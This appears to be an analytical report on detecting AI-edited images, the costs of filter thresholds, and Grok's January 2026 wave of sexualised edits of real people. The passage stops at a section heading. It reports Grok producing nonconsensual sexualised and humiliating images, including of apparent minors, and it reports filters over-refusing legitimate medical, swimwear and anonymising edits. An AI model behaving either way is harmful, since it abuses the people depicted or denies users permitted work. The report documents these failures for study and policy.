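Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID by May 2026 and more than 180 billion by October. OpenAI adopted it in May for images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface. Google opened its detector to the public in early October. It also recognises marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Apple is due to follow. The public site bars automated bulk checks, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). But Google and OpenAI both offer detection services for developers, so an image editor could check uploads automatically.

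A detected watermark may not show whether an image began as a photograph of a real person. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes the mark as identifying content that AI has generated or altered. The detector's sample result says that a file "was made or edited with Google AI", and OpenAI says its own tool looks for signs that OpenAI products have "processed" a file. So if Mara asks a chatbot to brighten the sky in a holiday photograph of herself, the result may carry the same watermark as a portrait of someone who never existed.

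If an editor treated the watermark as evidence that the person was invented, Mara would therefore lose her protection because she had retouched her own photograph. This mistake is realistic, since Ren found that several chatbots allowed the use of a real person's likeness once a record labeled the picture as AI-generated. It could become more common as routine AI retouching adds watermarks to more photographs of real people. A C2PA record can distinguish an edited photograph from a wholly generated picture, but only if the record survives and the signer described the picture honestly.

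### Why a missing record means little

Most adoption figures concern AI-generated pictures, and even there coverage has been patchy. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey, made before OpenAI adopted SynthID, in which 38 per cent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18 per cent used C2PA-style labels. Those shares should rise with commitments such as the European code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which Google signed in July 2026 (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Cameras are further behind. The first phone with credentials in its own camera app came out only in 2025, and people still use and share pictures from older phones.

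A small calculation shows how this affects a file with no signal at all. Suppose that half of the lifelike pictures that reach an editor are photographs and half are generated. Write *c* for the share of photographs that arrive with a valid camera record, and *g* for the share of generated pictures that arrive with a detectable AI mark. If neither signal ever appears on the wrong kind of picture, then

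P(photograph | no signal) = (1 − *c*) ÷ [(1 − *c*) + (1 − *g*)].

The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

| Photographs with a camera record | Generated pictures with an AI mark | Chance that a picture with no signal is a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 49.5% |
| 2% | 40% | 62.0% |
| 90% | 40% | 14.3% |

In the first row, the missing camera record changes the estimate by half a percentage point. Its absence is informative only when nearly every photograph has a record that survives copying, as in the last row. Even there, the 14 per cent chance that the photograph shows a real person is too high for a provider that considers one abusive edit as bad as twenty wrongful refusals. If every sexualising edit of a real person lacked consent, that provider should allow the edit only when the chance is below 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent.

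The companies that run these tools also conclude little from a blank result. According to the detector's FAQ, which Rijo summarises, a file without SynthID may come from a model that doesn't use it or may have lost the mark through heavy editing. OpenAI gives similar reasons on its help page and adds that some of its pictures predate its use of these signals.

### When a record is present, missing or contradictory

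If a photograph's provenance record has been stripped, there is usually no way to tell that it ever had one. Sometimes a trace remains, such as a damaged record whose hash no longer matches the file, or a watermark that survived after the record was lost. Even then, an upload or a format change probably caused the loss, so the loss alone is weak evidence of bad intent.

A picture's signed record can contradict its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures, added an invisible watermark that identified them as AI-generated, and attached signed records. Some records disclosed the AI origin, while others described only a human edit. Both kinds passed the cryptographic checks because the standard doesn't require signers to disclose AI generation. A public verification tool described the same picture as AI-generated with the first record and as human-edited with the second. The tool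 didn't check the watermark, and in each case it warned only that it didn't recognise the research certificate.

The remedy was to read both signals and compare them. This classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies altered by compression and other everyday changes. But the test was easy. The decoder recovered about half of the watermark's bits from unmarked pictures, no better than guessing, and at least 90 per cent from every marked one, so a threshold of 75 per cent separated the two groups. Nemecek and colleagues used a single watermark they had added themselves, and they tested no camera photographs.

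That last omission matters most for an image editor. If Mara retouches her photograph with an AI tool and then saves it in a program that records only an ordinary edit, the picture will have a watermark indicating AI use but a valid record that doesn't mention it. The joint check would label the picture an "authenticated fake", even though the woman in it is real. The contradiction shows that the record is incomplete, but not whether the person in the picture is real.

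A cautious service could respond to a request for a sexualising edit as follows.

| What the service finds | What it suggests | Cautious response |
|---|---|---|
| A valid camera record | A lifelike person in the picture is probably real | Refuse unless the service has verified that person's consent |
| A record or watermark showing AI use | An AI tool made or altered the picture | Judge whether the figure looks like a real person, as for any other upload |
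| No record | Very little | Rely on the other checks and don't relax them |
| Signs of a stripped record | The file changed after signing, often for ordinary reasons | Treat it as having no record, and use any watermark that remains |
| A record and a watermark that disagree | At least one account of the picture is incomplete | Assume a real person, and don't accuse the user of forgery |

Provenance would not change the decision of a provider that already refuses sexualising edits of every lifelike figure. It can change a decision only where the provider's rules treat photographs and generated pictures differently. The provider could then use a camera record to overrule a detector that has mistaken a photograph for a generated face.

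A provider needs better evidence than an AI label before it relaxes a rule. For example, it might want to let a game designer make a revealing costume for a character that the provider's own model created. It could keep a log showing that the model worked from text alone, without a photograph. To connect an upload to that log, it could require both the right watermark data and a match with a stored numerical fingerprint of the picture. Gowal and colleagues suggest this combination as a defence against forged watermarks, but they note that fingerprint matching costs more and produces more false matches as the database grows. Even a perfect log can't rule out an accidental resemblance to a real person.

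### Matching a list of known images

A service can also ask whether it has seen a picture before. Cryptographic hashes are too sensitive for this, because resizing a file changes them completely. Perceptual hashing instead summarises how a picture looks. PDQ, a method that Meta released in 2019, shrinks the picture to a small grey version and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark in it. For each pattern it records a 1 if the pattern is stronger than the median and a 0 if it is weaker. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions in which their hashes differ:

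distance(*a*, *b*) = number of positions *i* where *a*ᵢ ≠ *b*ᵢ.

A resized copy might differ from the original in a handful of positions. If the bits of two unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, they would differ in 128 positions on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A service that accepted up to 30 differences as a match would then almost never match unrelated pictures. But many real photographs share a layout, such as a bright sky over dark ground, so false matches are more common than this model implies. A long list also gives each upload more chances of a false match, as a large gallery of faces does.

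StopNCII, a free service that the British charity SWGfL launched in 2021, uses such hashes to limit the spread of intimate images. An adult who is in an intimate picture selects it on their own phone or computer. The device computes the hash, so the picture never leaves it. StopNCII adds the hash to a list it shares with participating companies, including Meta and TikTok. When someone uploads a picture with a matching hash, the company can review it under its own rules and remove it. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service, called Take It Down, for pictures of people under 18.

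These lists work well against copies. The woman in the Canadian case against Pornhub's operator had to pursue hundreds of copies of one video. A shared list could spare someone in her position much of that work on participating sites. The same technology can help platforms comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies of a reported image.

A hash list of intimate images can't stop the first edit. The stranger starts from a holiday photograph, which isn't on the list because it isn't an intimate image. The edited picture can't be on the list either, because it didn't exist until the model produced it. Mara can submit it only after she learns of it, and others may have seen it by then. Listing it blocks later copies, but another edit with a different pose would produce a new picture with a new hash.

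If Mara listed the holiday photograph itself, an image editor could technically refuse sexualising edits of any source image that matched it. The list would have to be separate from StopNCII's, because a platform that removed everything on StopNCII's list would delete the ordinary picture from her own profile. Matching files avoids collecting biometric data, but it protects only the files listed. Mara would have to add every photograph of herself that anyone could copy, including those on friends' pages that she has never seen, and the stranger could still take a new one on the street. Matching her face would cover new photographs, but with all the difficulties of a face gallery.

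An editor can still use the existing lists more narrowly, to recognize uploaded intimate pictures that their subjects have already reported. A match is a strong reason to refuse any edit, whatever the prompt.

### Whose account posted the picture

A social network with a built-in editor, such as X with Grok's edit button, has records of which account posted a picture, when, who could see it and which account is requesting the edit. A separate editing service receives only a file. It could search the web for earlier copies, but the oldest copy it finds may not be the original, and private posts won't appear.

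When the stranger asks for an edit directly on Mara's post, the network can detect that the request comes from a different account. This is good evidence that the person asking isn't the person depicted, but it doesn't rule out permission, since a partner acting with her consent would also be using a different account. For a sexualising edit, this evidence justifies at least asking the account owner first.

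The opposite inference is much weaker. If the same account posted the picture and requests the edit, that shows only that one user controls both. People often post photographs of friends, children, colleagues and celebrities, and a stranger who reposts Mara's photograph owns that post.

The odds rule used earlier for live checks also applies here. Suppose that 80 per cent of consenting requests come from the account that posted the picture, and 10 per cent of nonconsenting ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds of consent by eight. If consenting and nonconsenting requests were initially equally common, the odds after a pass would be 8 to 1, well below the 20 to 1 that the cautious provider wanted. The real figures could easily be worse, because people who learn about this check can repost a picture from their own account before requesting an edit.

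Verifying the account holder's identity wouldn't solve this problem, just as verifying uploaders didn't solve it on Pornhub. A former boyfriend who took the holiday photograph and posted it first, under his own name, would pass every test of ownership even though he isn't the person in the picture.

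## What wrongful refusals cost

Each of these checks also stops people who mean no harm, such as a shop selling swimwear, a nurse preparing a leaflet, or Mara retouching her own holiday photo. The share of refusals that are wrong depends on both the filter and how common abuse is, as the earlier precision example showed.

### How many refusals are correct

Suppose a service receives one million requests to edit pictures of people, and its filter has a recall of 96 per cent and a wrongful refusal rate of 2 per cent. These figures and the shares of abuse in the table are illustrative, though the recall is close to OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT Images 2.0 on adversarial prompts.

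| Share of edits that are abusive | Abusive edits caught | Abusive edits missed | Legitimate edits blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 960 | 40 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 9,600 | 400 | 19,800 | 33% |
| 50% | 480,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

The filter is the same in every row. If *a* is the abusive share, *R* the recall and *w* the wrongful refusal rate, then

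share of blocks that are correct = *aR* ÷ [*aR* + (1 − *a*)*w*].

At these rates, half the blocks are correct when about 2 per cent of edits are abusive. An app built to undress people would probably be closer to the last row, and an editor used mainly for portraits and holiday pictures would probably be closer to the first. The wrongful refusal rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand for half the blocks in the first row to be correct.

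Real rates of wrongful refusal can be lower than 2 per cent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers an older image generator, reports 0.4 per cent on prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, and 0.7 per cent when the chat model could also refuse. Those prompts were text only, so the rates for edits may differ. The rates were between 8.8 and 14.1 per cent on prompts about erotic content that were written to probe the safeguards.

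A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for a few people. Suppose 3 per cent of legitimate edits involve swimwear, underwear or medical pictures, and a filter blocks 40 per cent of those and 0.8 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is about 2 per cent, but edits in the small group are wrongly refused fifty times as often as the others.

### Choosing a threshold

Many monitors apply a threshold to a score, as face matching does, and a lower threshold catches more abuse but blocks more legitimate edits. For *N* requests, the expected cost of a threshold is

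cost = *N* × [*a*(1 − *R*) × harm of a missed abusive edit + (1 − *a*)*w* × harm of a wrongful refusal].

The next table applies this to a million edits, 1 per cent of them abusive, at three invented settings of one filter. A wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm, and a missed abusive edit counts as 20, 100 or 500 units.

| Setting | Recall | Wrongful refusal rate | Cost at 20 | Cost at 100 | Cost at 500 |
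|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.5% | 24,950 | 104,950 | 504,950 |
| Middle | 96% | 2% | 27,800 | 59,800 | 219,800 |
| Strict | 99% | 6% | 61,400 | 69,400 | 109,400 |

The setting with the lowest total is different in each cost column. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops 300 more abusive edits but also blocks 39,600 more legitimate ones, or 132 for each abusive edit stopped. A provider that makes this move in effect treats one abusive edit as at least as bad as 132 wrongful refusals.

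OpenAI's 2025 figures show a similar trade-off. In tests based on outside testers' attempts to break the safeguards, letting the chat model refuse as well cut unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the same change moved each rate by only 0.3 percentage points. A provider that tuned its filter only on adversarial conversations would misjudge how many more wrongful refusals the extra layer causes for ordinary users.

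The formula needs both harms on one scale, and it's hard to see what that scale would be. A missed edit harms the depicted person, who may never have used the service and whose picture can circulate for years, while a user who is wrongly refused often loses a few minutes and tries another tool. Complaints are a poor guide to the balance between the two errors, because users can complain or cancel a subscription, whereas Mara may not know the picture exists.

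Many people would also say that no number of small annoyances can add up to one serious violation. On that view, the 19,800 blocked edits in the first table could never outweigh the 400 missed ones. But some wrongful refusals are more than annoyances, particularly when they repeatedly affect someone whose living depends on pictures.

### Who is refused

Some of the best measurements for sexual content come from tests of models that generate pictures from text alone. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and 1,785 that are harmful. A language model wrote the harmless prompts, and the researchers kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. They tested a sample of the harmless prompts and all the harmful ones on four image models, one of them through two interfaces. The table gives the results for sexual content.

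| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100.0% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a safety checker | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Cheng and colleagues found that safety and wrongful refusal rose together across systems and categories, with a rank correlation of 0.898, and they call this a fundamental trade-off. The figures for sexual content suggest a looser relationship. Imagen 3 and DALL-E 3 both refused nearly every harmful prompt, but Imagen 3 refused about twice as many harmless ones. A provider can therefore reduce wrongful refusals by building a better filter as well as by moving the threshold.

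These rates show that filters with excellent recall can wrongly flag a large share of harmless requests that touch on sex or the body. They don't measure how often ordinary users are refused, because the researchers selected prompts that invite refusal. All the models are now old, and none of the prompts came with a source image.

Filters can block people from making innocent edits to their own pictures. When OpenAI launched its 2025 image generator, it didn't allow edits to photographs of children, and it set its classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. This caution is easy to defend because it protects children, but it can also exclude young-looking adults. On test images, the classifier recognised only 77.6 per cent of lifelike adults as adults. OpenAI warned that it might flag younger-looking adults as children, and those adults then couldn't edit their own portraits.

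Sellers of underwear and swimwear face a filter that may react to the product itself. For the Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through image-moderation software from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. When one of them, Gianluca Mauro, posed bare-chested in long trousers, Microsoft's software put the chance that the picture was "racy", or sexually suggestive, below 22 per cent. The score rose to 97 per cent when Mauro put on a bra, and was 99 per cent when the bra was held beside Mauro instead. A more modest pose wouldn't get a shop's picture past such a filter.

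The same software did badly on health material. On a U.S. National Cancer Institute picture showing how to examine a breast, Google's software gave its highest score for raciness, Microsoft's rated the picture sexually explicit with 82 per cent confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Microsoft's also rated a picture of a pregnant belly sexually suggestive with 90 per cent confidence. An image editor that used a similar filter might refuse to crop a picture for a breast cancer leaflet.

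The Guardian also found people who had lost income because of Instagram's moderation, not because of an image editor. Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding who relies on Instagram for customers, said removals and reduced visibility had "devastated" her business. She began hiding nipples in her pictures, though she found doing so offensive to art and to women. Carolina Are, a researcher and pole dance instructor, found that Instagram had left her pictures out of a hashtag for women's fitness while the equivalent hashtag for men still showed oiled bodybuilders.

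Better statistics are available for artists. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three publicly available nudity classifiers on 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had already censored. The classifiers flagged between 21.5 and 47.9 per cent of these works as unsafe. They flagged between 7.4 and 35.8 per cent of a less selective sample, 3,173 nudes from the WikiArt collection. Riccio and colleagues count every flag as an error because they assume that artistic nudity is safe, but a platform that bans all nudity would count many of the flags as correct.

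A journalist may need to blur a victim's face or cover an injury before publishing a photograph, and a person who has received an abusive picture may want to do the same before showing it to the police. These edits reduce harm, but the Gemini and GPT systems tested in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* blocked about one in five requests to obscure or anonymise unsafe images. A filter that checks only the image cannot distinguish a request to cover it from a request to spread it.

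A service that bans sexualising edits of real people refuses such edits by design, even for consenting adult performers. A benchmark whose labels follow that service's policy therefore won't count those refusals as errors.

### Whether nudity classifiers misfire more on women

The Guardian found that the software rated women as more suggestive than comparable men. For example, Microsoft's software gave a picture of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96 per cent and a picture of two men in underwear 14 per cent. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that the company's initial results did not suggest more false positives for women. The journalists chose the photographs, so their examples show that large gaps occur but not how common they are.

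Riccio and colleagues provide a more systematic test with the WikiArt nudes. The last column uses a separate set of pornographic pictures.

| Classifier | Nudes of women flagged | Nudes of men flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |

Two of the three classifiers flagged art showing women significantly more often than art showing men. OpenNSFW2 didn't, although it flagged far more art of both kinds. Private Detector had the fewest false alarms on art, but it also missed over a quarter of the pornography, so it seems more permissive rather than better at telling art from pornography. Of the 81 artworks that all three flagged, 93 per cent showed at least one woman, but one would expect a large majority anyway because the collection has about four times as many female nudes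 as male ones.

The evidence points to a bias against women in some classifiers but not all, and the size of the gap varies widely. Several other findings that seem to show this bias are harder to interpret. *Large image datasets* (2020) reports that one nudity model gave its highest average scores to categories of pictures dominated by young women, including 0.859 out of 1 for bikinis. But the bikini category also included voyeuristic beach photographs, so some of the high scores may have been justified. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) repeats the warning that these detectors flag women more often, but it cites the Guardian's investigation rather than measuring the bias itself.

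There is less evidence for other groups. Riccio and colleagues note that older methods, which measured the proportion of skin in a picture, could misclassify people in bikinis, especially those with larger bodies. In DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), Google's software rated search results for Brazilian, Thai and Ukrainian women as racy more often than results for American women. The pictures themselves may have differed, so this doesn't measure the software's errors. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) cautions that such classifiers may disproportionately flag "certain identities or bodies", which is a reason to test for the problem but not a finding.

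One likely cause is the labelling. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Guardian that straight men probably labelled the training pictures, and that they might see exercise in a picture of a man but something sexual in a picture of a woman. She was guessing who the labellers were, but a classifier does learn its labellers' judgements.

Later systems can use more context. Riccio and colleagues found that a model combining pictures and text distinguished art from pornography better than the picture-only classifiers. OpenAI says it has moved from matching pictures against a list of categories towards assessing the real harm of the result. It is unknown whether this has reduced the gap between women and men in OpenAI's products, because neither its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor the card for version 2.5 breaks down filter errors by the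 sex, skin colour or body type of the person shown.

Women are the main targets of sexualising edits, and if the gap persists, they will also be refused more often when they edit their own pictures.

### How broadly to refuse

The case for broad refusal is that a provider can't confirm consent from the picture and the prompt. By refusing, it can at least avoid taking part, and it can reverse a mistaken refusal far more easily than it can recall a published picture. A simple ban is also easier to apply consistently. If a service makes an exception for art or medicine, a stranger with Mara's photograph can claim to be an artist.

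Defenders of this view often add that a refused user can go elsewhere, which is true when only one provider in a varied market is cautious. Users have fewer alternatives as other providers adopt the same rule, which the new laws encourage. Switching may also be hard for a small business that has built its work around one tool.

The head of model behaviour at OpenAI made the opposing case in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay published when the 2025 generator launched. It argues that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what people may create, and that broad bans feel safe only because their harms are hard to see. People discount small everyday pleasures when they weigh them against a hypothetical worst case, and nobody counts the good uses that never happen. Refusals can also insult people. An earlier model had declined to make a person in a picture look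 heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that these traits were offensive.

This is a good argument against refusing out of discomfort, but it is weaker when the picture shows someone else. A user's creative freedom doesn't include a right to another person's body. Mara has an interest in free expression too, since she may stop posting photographs if any of them can be turned into pornography. OpenAI evidently saw the difference, since it adopted more permissive policies in general at that launch but said it had heightened safeguards against sexual deepfakes.

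The two sides therefore disagree less about explicit edits of real people than about requests that resemble them. Broad refusal is easiest to justify where a wrongly permitted edit would seriously harm someone. Blocking a breast examination leaflet that the filter mistakes for pornography protects nobody, and a provider can fix that error without allowing any more sexualising edits.

### Ways to reduce the cost

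A service could ask for verification instead of refusing outright. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) recommends requiring it for edits that affect a person's identity. Suppose half of the 19,800 people wrongly blocked at a 1 per cent abuse rate are editing pictures of themselves, and 95 per cent of those pass a live face check. The service would recover 9,405 legitimate edits. If 1 per cent of the 9,600 blocked abusers also passed, it would allow 96 more abusive edits. Verification would be worthwhile if one abusive edit is as bad as twenty wrongful refusals, but not if it is as bad as a hundred.

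These numbers are also invented, and they assume that people will complete the verification. Someone who wants a brighter sky in a photo is unlikely to scan their face to get it. Verification suits intimate edits of oneself much better than harmless requests that the filter should have allowed.

A service can also offer a safer edit. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model that checks a generated picture and, if it finds a problem, alters the picture over several rounds instead of blocking it. They compared it with four conventional filters on images generated from OVERT's prompts and others. The filters wrongly rejected between 0.83 and 31.42 per cent of the safe OVERT images, while SafeEditor rejected 0.13 per cent. But the researchers counted a rejection only if the picture was still unacceptable after three rounds, so SafeEditor's figure leaves out harmless pictures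 that the model changed needlessly.

Changing the request beforehand has the same drawback. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts about sexual content, DALL-E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT fell from 36.5 to 7 per cent, but a third of the rewritten prompts no longer meant the same thing. Imagen 3 still refused half of the rewritten prompts. Either approach is risky for a photograph of a real person, because a milder version of a sexualising edit may still sexualise them, as Grok's suggestions to the Guardian showed. A safe alternative would leave the person's clothing and pose alone and change only something like the background.

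Appeals help when the user knows that a refusal has happened and why. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the company's API rejects pictures that ChatGPT would produce. According to the error message quoted in the post, the filter blocked the finished picture for sexual content. The message also includes a request number and a contact address for disputing the decision. Instagram's users got much less information when their posts quietly disappeared from view. Still, an appeal takes time, a human reviewer may have to look at a private picture, and abusers can appeal too. Successful appeals can reveal the filter's typical mistakes but not its error rate, because most people who are wrongly refused probably give up.

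Setting separate thresholds for different kinds of edits may offer the largest gain. Suppose that 50,000 of the million edits involve nudity, underwear, swimwear or a change of clothing, and that 9,500 of the 10,000 abusive edits are among them. If the provider applied the strict setting from the earlier table to this group and the loose setting to everything else, it would miss about 145 abusive edits and wrongly block about 7,200 legitimate ones. Applying the middle setting to all edits would miss 400 and wrongly block 19,800.

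That improvement on both counts depends on the strict setting's 6 per cent wrongful refusal rate holding within the sensitive group, and OVERT gives reason to doubt that it would. If the rate there were 40 per cent, the provider would wrongly block about 21,000 edits, slightly more than with a single threshold. Over three quarters of them would come from the sensitive group, which includes the swimwear sellers and health educators whom filters already refuse most. A provider that uses separate thresholds therefore needs to measure wrongful refusals within each group, because an overall average would not show the higher rate in the sensitive group.

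## How Grok's safeguards performed before and after January 2026

In January 2026, xAI tightened the limits on Grok's image editor, which many people were already using to undress strangers in photos. Because Grok is a hosted model, xAI could change its behavior for all users within days. Researchers sampled the images Grok posted publicly, and reporters later checked what it would still produce. This evidence is rougher than an ideal test, which would send the same requests to every version of the product before and after the change and count how many were blocked.

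### One editor behind three products

X users could tag the @Grok account under any post, and it replied in public with a picture. They could also use a private chatbot inside X, or go to the separate Grok app and website. Pictures from the chatbot, the app and the website stayed private unless the user shared a link.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada traced xAI's rollout of the editor. The @Grok account gained image generation in March 2025 and editing about a month later. xAI put the July 2025 model, which preserved faces better, into all three products. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people, so a stranger no longer had to save Mara's photograph and upload it elsewhere to edit it.

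X and xAI said they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make nonconsensual sexual images. Three days later Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the @Grok account in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

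xAI told the Commissioner that it then made these changes.

| Date | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying subscribers could generate images | @Grok account |
| 8 January | Block on sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | @Grok account |
| 14 January | The same block, for all users | Chatbot inside X, app and website |

The public announcement of 14 January was narrower than the last row. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the company said it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the block on altered photographs applied worldwide, while the block on newly generated pictures of this kind applied only where they were illegal. Later tests give some evidence on whether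 the app and website were actually covered.

### Three estimates of the surge

The first large sample came from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 20,000 images that the @Grok account had made for some 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering by content. One of Google's Gemini models labelled each image for whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. It found minimal attire in 53 per cent of the images, and four in five of the people in those images appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got matching proportions, though with a sample that small, the margin of error for a share near one half is about ten percentage points.

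The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The sample contained 12,995 such pictures, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center then scaled up:

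estimated total = sexualised images in the sample × (all images ÷ images in the sample).

Each sampled image represented about 231 images, which gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images in eleven days. Sampling error on that total is only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children, 23,338, is less precise because it is based on 101 sampled images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

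Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January, one to identify images of women and the other to classify those images as sexual or not. The reporters checked a selection by hand, then applied the resulting share of sexual images of women to the whole nine days.

| | AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
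| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | About 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Anyone sexualised, including by swimwear | Sexualised women |
| Share | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The two totals differ mainly because the Times counted only women, covered two fewer days and chose a conservative estimate. Neither total includes private pictures from the app and website.

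### Why a bikini is not evidence of abuse

All three counts describe the finished images, so they don't establish that the people shown were real or had not consented. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts. A woman shown in a bikini may already have been wearing it in the source image, and she may be an invented character or the user herself.

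The counts also miss some abuse. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests. Other users then asked Grok for humiliating changes, including a Nazi uniform, and Grok complied. A measure of how much clothing people wear would miss that picture because the uniform covers the body.

For *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*, Reuters counted public requests to Grok over ten minutes at midday on a Friday in early January. It found 102 attempts to have Grok edit photographs of people to show them in bikinis, and most of the targets were young women. This is better evidence that users were targeting real people, although a ten-minute count can't establish a daily rate and a request doesn't show that Grok complied.

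Bouchaud also found that 97.5 per cent of the replies that mentioned @Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post. Many of those replies asked questions instead of requesting pictures, and the author of a post is not always the person in it. Still, if most of the surge had come from people editing their own photographs, far more people would probably have tagged Grok under their own posts.

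The number of nonconsensual pictures would be large even if many of the Center's 3 million showed people who weren't real or who had consented. If 90 per cent showed real people and 95 per cent of those were made without consent, about 2.6 million would be nonconsensual. If both shares were 50 per cent, the figure would be 750,000. These percentages are hypothetical.

Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6 per cent of Bouchaud's images, so a filter for famous faces would have caught few of them. The public figures who appeared most often were politicians, businessmen and footballers, not necessarily in sexualised images. Bouchaud concludes that most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

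### The fall on X

By 13 and 14 January, the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from 53 per cent to below 10 per cent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok went from posting about 113 such images for every 100 others to posting fewer than about 11. If users had kept requesting the same mix of images, the new limits would have stopped about nine in ten of these images.

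That assumption is doubtful. xAI introduced the block and the subscriber limit together on 8 January, so the people using the editor changed at the same time as the filter. Some users may also have moved on when the trend passed or governments began to threaten action. The figure therefore doesn't measure recall. The timing suggests that the 8 January changes mattered more than the wider block of 14 January, which came too late to explain much of a fall that researchers could already see by then.

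The filter may also have moved some pictures just outside the category. Conger and colleagues found that after the January changes, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A labelling model used to detect underwear and bikinis could easily classify a leotard as ordinary clothing, even though the woman in the picture might not see much difference.

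New limits don't remove existing images. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

The fall is too large to dismiss, even with these qualifications. A provider that controls its servers can quickly cut the public output of sexualised pictures without solving the problem of consent. This also reflects badly on xAI, which could presumably have imposed these limits in December.

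### The app and the website

AI Forensics, working with WIRED, found that Grok's app and website could produce far more explicit pictures than @Grok did on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok pictures of people it suspected were minors, and it passed them to French regulators. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not apply to the app or the website, although xAI had told the Canadian regulator that its block had covered both since 14 January. Either the block didn't extend as far as xAI said, or it worked badly.

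A user whom @Grok refused could switch to the same company's less guarded app. Fewer people see a picture made privately there, at least at first, but the person depicted is less likely to learn that it exists. Researchers can sample @Grok's replies because they are public, but they can't see what users make privately in the app, so a drop in these images on X can hide the app's continued use.

In early February, a reporter at The Verge tested the private route by uploading photographs of himself and asking Grok to remove his clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). Grok did so for free in the app, in the chatbot inside X and on the website, which didn't require an account. It put him in bikinis, fetish gear and sexual positions, and it added genitals he hadn't asked for. It sometimes blurred a result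 but rarely refused.

Engadget is cautious in contrasting how Grok's block worked for men and women, and the evidence for a difference is thin. One male reporter's test with photographs of himself can show that the block failed for him, but not how often it failed for men or that it worked for women. Reuters' examples include a woman whom Grok put in a bikini after the January announcement. The male reporter had also consented to the edits, though xAI's stated rule covered all real people.

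### What happened when users admitted there was no consent

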